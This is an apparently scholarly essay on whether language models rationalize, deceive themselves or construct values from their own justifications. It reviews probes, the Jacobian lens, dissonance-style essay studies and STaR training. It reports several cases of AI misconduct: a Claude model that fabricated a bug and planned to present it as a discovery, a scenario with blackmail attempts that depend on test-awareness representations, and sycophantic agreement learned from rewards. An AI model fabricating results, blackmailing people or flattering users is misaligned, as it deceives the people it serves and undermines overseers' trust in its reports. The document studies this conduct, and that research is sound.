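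Neither test shows whether the preference was well founded, as with the reader who distrusted the ice-cream study. An expert's word is a good reason to favour an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggested each option in turn, so most of the hints were wrong, but the models had no access to that information. The aligned responses are also ambiguous. Like Ruth, who had both a wish and a memory, a model may have two sufficient causes for its answer, and the hint may still have led it to check the argument less carefully.

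Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to detect the influence of hints that the traces did not mention. Probes applied before the model had written anything predicted whether it would switch to the suggested answer, with scores between 0.65 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned responses, these early probes did about as well as another model, GPT-5-nano, did after reading the whole trace, and probes applied at the end of the trace did better.

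In one model, a probe could identify the suggested option 99 per cent of the time at the start of the trace, barely more often than chance in the middle, and 95 per cent of the time near the end. The probe can't have been detecting only the answer the model was about to write, because probes at the end of the trace could identify the suggested option even when the model went on to reject it. But a model can retain the hint without regarding its own argument as poor, and the self-deception account requires something like that judgment.

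### Error, lying and self-deception

Suppose an agent fails to download a sales report and tells the user that sales rose by 12 per cent. If it took the failure for a glitch and supplied a likely figure, it made an error. If it registered that it had invented the figure and told the user it came from the report, it lied, assuming a model can lie. To deceive itself, it would have to register in some way that it had no adequate source, yet treat the figure as established in its own reasoning, perhaps by using it to plan next year's budget.

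On D'Cruz's pretense account, the agent would have to pretend to find out what sales had been while some part of it represented this as a pretense. Both accounts therefore require a model to represent its reasons as inadequate while presenting them as adequate. They differ over whether the model ends up accepting the conclusion. The most useful sign of acceptance is probably whether the model relies on the conclusion in later decisions when there is nobody to persuade.

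Asking a model afterwards can't settle what it represented when it answered. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this objection to a study by Wu and colleagues, who asked models whether one entity could contact another under a set of rules. They compared each answer with the model's answer to a simpler question, which they took to be its real belief. But the second answer shows only what the model favours on an easier problem. To establish deception, researchers would need independent evidence that the model had a deceptive aim and that the prospect of misleading someone helped to cause its answer. Human memory raises a similar problem, since Goethals and Reckman's students misremembered their old opinions about busing.

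The same caution applies to an experiment in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026). Models saw pairs of their own responses, one of which a monitor had flagged as deceptive, but weren't told that they had written them. When asked which response they would give, they mostly rejected the flagged one. One model chose it with a probability of at most 0.08 in every condition, though another did no better than chance on questions involving disinformation. D'Cruz's rationalizers similarly disown their excuses when someone exposes them. But a model that recognizes a bad response next to a better one may not have recognized that it was bad while writing it.

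### What models represent while they argue

The Jacobian lens can be applied while a model is writing, which avoids the problem with questioning it afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues first asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two outcomes, neither obviously right, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then began its answer with the option it had rejected and let it continue. The model argued for that option in 88 per cent of cases and never switched to defending its original choice.

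The lens showed a strong "BUT", in capitals, immediately after the words that committed the model to the rejected option. The "BUT" was much weaker when the researchers had written in the option the model preferred, and in the version of the model before it was trained as an assistant. When they instead wrote in a factual error, such as the wrong capital of a country, or had a third person choose against his own obvious interests, the model nearly always corrected the mistake or stopped. It argued for the error only 3 per cent of the time.

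Johansson and colleagues' participants defended a face they had rejected, usually without noticing. Claude also defended an option it had rejected, but its activations showed a conflict. This is the nearest any of these experiments comes to pretense, but it falls short of what the account requires. The "BUT" appeared before the model had given any reasons, so it can't have been a judgement that the reasons were inadequate, and it seems to concern the choice instead. Both options were also defensible, and arguing well for an assigned side, as a debater does, is not self-deception.

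A case from an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to showing a model's reasons. The model had to find a bug in an operating system's code and failed, so it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. "Fake" persisted while the model wavered between the fabrication and another honest attempt. The model apparently represented its evidence as bad while planning to present it as good. But it planned to mislead the user, so this looks like lying. The case would suggest self-deception only if the model then treated the bug as real in its own work.

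Representations like these can affect what a model does. In a scenario that tempted Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, Gurnee and colleagues removed the components of its activations for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model then said the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, up from none. Researchers could use the same method on an excuse. If removing "fake" made a model rely on its fabricated bug in later work, that would be evidence that the representation had kept it from believing the excuse.

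The lens lists single words without showing how they are related, so "BUT" doesn't reveal what the objection was. Gurnee and colleagues also found that models can carry out automatic processing without the representations that the lens detects, and they warn that the same might be true of a well-practised misbehaviour. If a model gives a familiar excuse and the lens shows no sign of doubt, the model may never have registered the excuse as poor, or the lens may have missed that it did. D'Cruz expects the most skilled human rationalizers to lose all awareness that their story is false, and from the outside they would be just as hard to tell apart from people who never knew.

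## Whether a language model can learn values from its own justifications

An excuse can affect what a model does later even if the model never registered that the excuse was poor. Cushman thinks people can benefit from constructing reasons for what they have done and then adopting them. A model can easily write reasons for an answer it has already given. It could adopt them within a conversation, because its later answers depend partly on what it has already written. It could also adopt them in training, if developers train it on reasons it wrote.

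Suppose a model usually advises people to tell the truth and says, when asked, that it values honesty. It may be describing a value that already guided its advice. If it had been advising this only out of habit, and gave honesty more weight after writing reasons for it, it constructed the value. If its advice changed over many rounds of training and the reasons it wrote don't explain the change, its values drifted. The model might say the same thing about honesty in each case, so researchers have to look at how its advice changed and why.

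### Describing a preference

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested whether models can describe preferences they acquired in training. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, received extra training on choices between options with several attributes. A model might learn to give a lot of weight to how bright a flat is and very little to its rent. The weights that best fitted the models' choices closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

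The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models' reports correlated with the weights that guided their choices, while reports from the same models without this training were almost uncorrelated with them. So the trained models weren't just guessing what most people care about. Training them on examples of accurate reports made their reports even more accurate.

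A model that can see its earlier choices could work out its preferences from them, as Bem's shopper decides she likes a shampoo because she remembers buying it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) prevents this by asking for the report in a separate conversation, where the model can't see its choices. It also generates each set of five weights at random, so the model can't guess them from general knowledge. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did this better than other models trained on the same data, and that their predictions changed when researchers changed the models' behaviour.

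A model might still infer its preference by imagining a choice and predicting what it would pick, but it would be describing a preference it already had. Cushman's argument requires more, because a person who rationalizes can use the new belief or desire in situations that her habit doesn't cover. To test this, researchers could train a model to prefer flats with more natural light, have it write down that preference, and see whether it gives natural light more weight when choosing an office than a copy that had the same training but never stated the preference.

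### Agreeing with an essay

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested whether a model adopts a view it has just argued for in the same conversation, using the essay method from research on cognitive dissonance. They asked GPT-4o to write an essay supporting Vladimir Putin, opposing him, or, for comparison, explaining the normal distribution. They then introduced what they called an unrelated task, asking it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales using its broad knowledge and ignoring the essay.

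Their second study used 900 conversations. In half, they told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which kind of essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they told it which kind to write. The table gives GPT-4o's average rating of Putin, in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
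| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Measured against the essay on the normal distribution, the shifts in ratings after both Putin essays were about a third larger when GPT-4o had an apparent choice. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, did not explain this. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has developed a functional analogue of a human self, though they think it is probably a kind of mimicry and say that it doesn't imply consciousness. They emphasize that the shifts are much larger than those in people. But they measured the shifts against how much the ratings varied, and repeated answers from one model probably vary less than answers from different people.

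GPT-4o's opinion of Putin shifted about three-quarters as much when it was ordered to write the essay. Dissonance theory doesn't predict this, because an order gives the writer an excuse. Inverse planning doesn't predict it either, because GPT-4o would have written the essay on request whatever it thought of Putin, so the essay reveals nothing about its opinion. The essay revealed little more when GPT-4o apparently had a choice, since the researchers had said which essay they wanted.

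Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, offer the simpler explanation that a model's answers depend on all the text before them. They repeated the first study three times, sometimes having GPT-4o write the essay and sometimes supplying it in the user's message. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay in both cases, which makes it hard to attribute the basic shift to consistency with one's own acts. But they did not repeat the comparison between choosing and following orders, and suggest only that its result may be one of the many odd effects that small changes in wording have on models. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answered that new data refute their critics' evidence, and that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance.

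The comparison with people is also shaky, because the large replication by Vaidis, Sleegers and their colleagues did not find the effect of free choice in people. GPT-4o has presumably learned from a lot of writing about dissonance experiments, so it may reproduce the expected result more reliably than people do.

### Deferring to an earlier answer

There is better evidence that models respond differently to an answer when they are told it is their own. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with a note that attributed a different answer to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o switched to favouring the planted answer 91 per cent of the time when the note attributed it to the model, 44 per cent when it attributed it to the user and 17 per cent when it attributed it to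 another AI. This resembles choice blindness, with a moral verdict swapped instead of a photograph. But the effect was much weaker in the five models that Wang and Koch group as newer, which adopted the answer attributed to them only 12 to 42 per cent of the time.

After a model adopted a planted answer, Wang and Koch argued for its original one. Seven of the eight models still favoured the planted answer in 26 to 47 per cent of cases, and the eighth, Qwen-2.5, did so in 86 per cent. They compare this to the way people defend positions they have committed to. But they repeated the false note along with the counterargument, so the note may simply have influenced the models again.

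The planted answers came without reasons, so these models adopted a verdict without first constructing a justification for it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) similarly reports that models become more confident in an answer when they can see that they gave it, though this tells them nothing new, and are then slower to change it when given contrary advice. This fits the idea that we learn from our choices less well than it fits Sharot and colleagues' suggestion that liking what we have chosen keeps us from constantly changing our minds. These effects depend on text in the conversation, so they won't last beyond it unless that text is saved or used to train the model.

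### Training on reasons for a known answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on reasons it had written itself. STaR stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner". They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, along with questions whose answers they knew and a few worked examples. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for each question.
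2. The researchers keep the rationales that led to correct answers.
3. For each question the model got wrong, they show it the correct answer and ask for a rationale that leads there.
4. They add these rationales to the collection but leave out the answer they had shown, as if the model had reasoned its way there unaided.
5. They train a fresh copy of the original model on the collection, use this copy to write the next set of rationales, and repeat until it stops improving.

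Zelikman and colleagues call the third step "rationalization". One of their questions is where you put your grapes just before checking out. Given the answer "grocery cart", the rationale is that the answer should be a place where people put groceries before paying.

On a set of common-sense questions like this one, GPT-J scored 36.6 per cent when given only worked examples and 60.0 per cent after training on the answers alone. STaR raised this to 68.8 per cent without the rationalization step and 72.5 per cent with it. On school mathematics, the step raised the score only from 10.1 to 10.7 per cent.

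The mathematics of this step is close to Cushman's. Let x be the question, y the answer and r a rationale. Without a hint, the model writes rationales with probability p(r | x). With the answer, it should write them with something like probability p(r | x, y), and by Bayes' rule:

p(r | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, r) × p(r | x)

This has the same form as the formula for inverse planning, with the rationale in place of the hypothesis and the answer in place of the act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of GPT-J's rationales are about where shops sell grapes and 10 per cent are about where shoppers hold their groceries. The first kind leads to "grocery cart" in 2 per cent of cases and the second in 90 per cent. Given that answer, the probability of the second kind rises from 10 to 83 per cent. Training on the resulting rationale makes the model more likely to reason this way about similar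 questions when it doesn't have the answer.

This is the closest counterpart to Cushman's two steps, since the model constructs reasons and training makes it adopt them. The rationales are post hoc, and the training data misrepresent how the model came to write them. On the motivated account, though, they aren't rationalizations, because the correct answer is a good reason to look for an argument that leads to it, just as the mathematician had good reason to look for a proof of a conjecture that was true. The researchers supplied the conclusion after the model had answered wrongly, so the model is more like a student working backwards from the answers at the end of a textbook than a person learning from her habits.

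A bad rationale can also lead to a correct answer. Some of GPT-J's rationales consisted only of a claim that the question implied the answer, or of relevant remarks that didn't support it. Guessing gets one in five of the common-sense questions right, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that bad reasoning would reach the correct answer even more often on yes-or-no questions. Asking people which rationales they find convincing may not solve this. In a small test, people were 74 per cent more likely to prefer the trained model's rationales to ones written by humans, but the researchers did not conclude that the model reasoned as well as people do.

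*Generative Reward Models* (2024) later applied the method to reward models, keeping only rationales that lead to the correct verdict and leaving out the rationalization step. A reward model often has to predict which of two responses people preferred, so a worthless rationale could lead to the correct verdict half the time.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR approximates a form of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Howe and Carroll rewarded their models for certain answers rather than correct ones, and the models learned to make excuses. Whether training on rewarded reasoning teaches a model good reasons therefore depends on what earns the reward.

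### What trained habits can teach

Cushman's argument likewise depends on where our unreasoned behaviour comes from. He attributes habits to reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train language models, so the parallel between people and models is closer than it might seem.

In a favourable case, experienced nurses might reward a model for asking a patient's age before suggesting a dose. When a user asks why it does this, the model writes that children need smaller doses because they weigh less. If it adopted this reason, it might also start asking about the weight of very small adults, although nobody had rewarded it for that. It would have learned from its habit much as a Fijian mother learns from a taboo when she works out that she shouldn't give her baby the forbidden fish.

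But a reward need not reflect anything worth knowing. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* assigns preferences at random, so a model that explained a random preference for light flats by concluding that dark ones are unhealthy would have no evidence for this belief. Similarly, a model that adds chocolate to recipes because a faulty reward model scores it highly would be wrong to conclude that people like chocolate in everything. These habits are no more informative than walking into the living room when you believe the cookies are in the kitchen, which tells you nothing about where the cookies are. They may do more harm, because training makes the model repeat the mistake, giving it many occasions to explain it.

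Moral values are harder still, because people's approval can depend on what they want to hear. Suppose users score a model higher when it agrees with them. The model learns to agree, and explains that it respects their right to make up their own minds. But it would have learned to agree whether or not respect required it, just as Dana would probably have kept the $20 whether or not she was entitled to it. So its agreement is almost no evidence about what respect requires.

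We could learn more from a model that kept telling users unwelcome truths even though they gave it lower scores for doing so. Something other than those scores must have produced this behaviour, perhaps the human writing the model first learned from. That writing contains much moral knowledge but also defences of slavery, so we would still have to judge whether the model had picked up a good habit.

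### Drifting without an answer key

Zelikman and colleagues suggest that STaR might also work on questions without known answers if researchers had the model answer each question many times and treated the most common answer as correct. This makes sense for arithmetic, where mistakes tend to differ from one another. On moral questions, the same method could turn a model's slight leaning toward one answer into a strong one.

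Suppose a model says in 60 of 100 attempts that a nurse may lie to comfort a dying patient. Researchers discard the 40 rationales for the opposite verdict and train the model on the other 60. The model will probably approve of the lie more often in the next round, so the researchers will have a larger majority to train on. Yet the model has received no new evidence, and its original leaning may have come from something as trivial as the order of the options. The woman walking her dog made the same mistake when she treated one aversion to the river path as ten pieces of evidence.

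To distinguish drift from constructing a value, researchers could check whether the change follows the content of the reasons. If the model justifies the nurse's lie by pointing to the patient's fear, training on its rationales should make it more tolerant of lies that comfort other frightened people, but not of lies to a tax inspector. If it becomes more tolerant of lying in general, or changes just as much when the researchers shuffle the rationales among unrelated questions, its values are drifting.

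Gradual change could also move a model further than a single strong argument would. Wang and Koch found that models moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards an opposing position when it was no more than two points from their own, but only 7 to 24 per cent of the way when it was at least four points away. If each round of training shifted a model's starting position slightly, the model might eventually hold a view it would have resisted if someone had argued for it at the start. This is a conjecture, because their experiments changed what the models read, not how they were trained. Asking the model whether its values had changed might not help, because even an accurate report would describe only its present preferences. To detect a change, researchers would need to keep a copy of the original model and compare the two models' answers.
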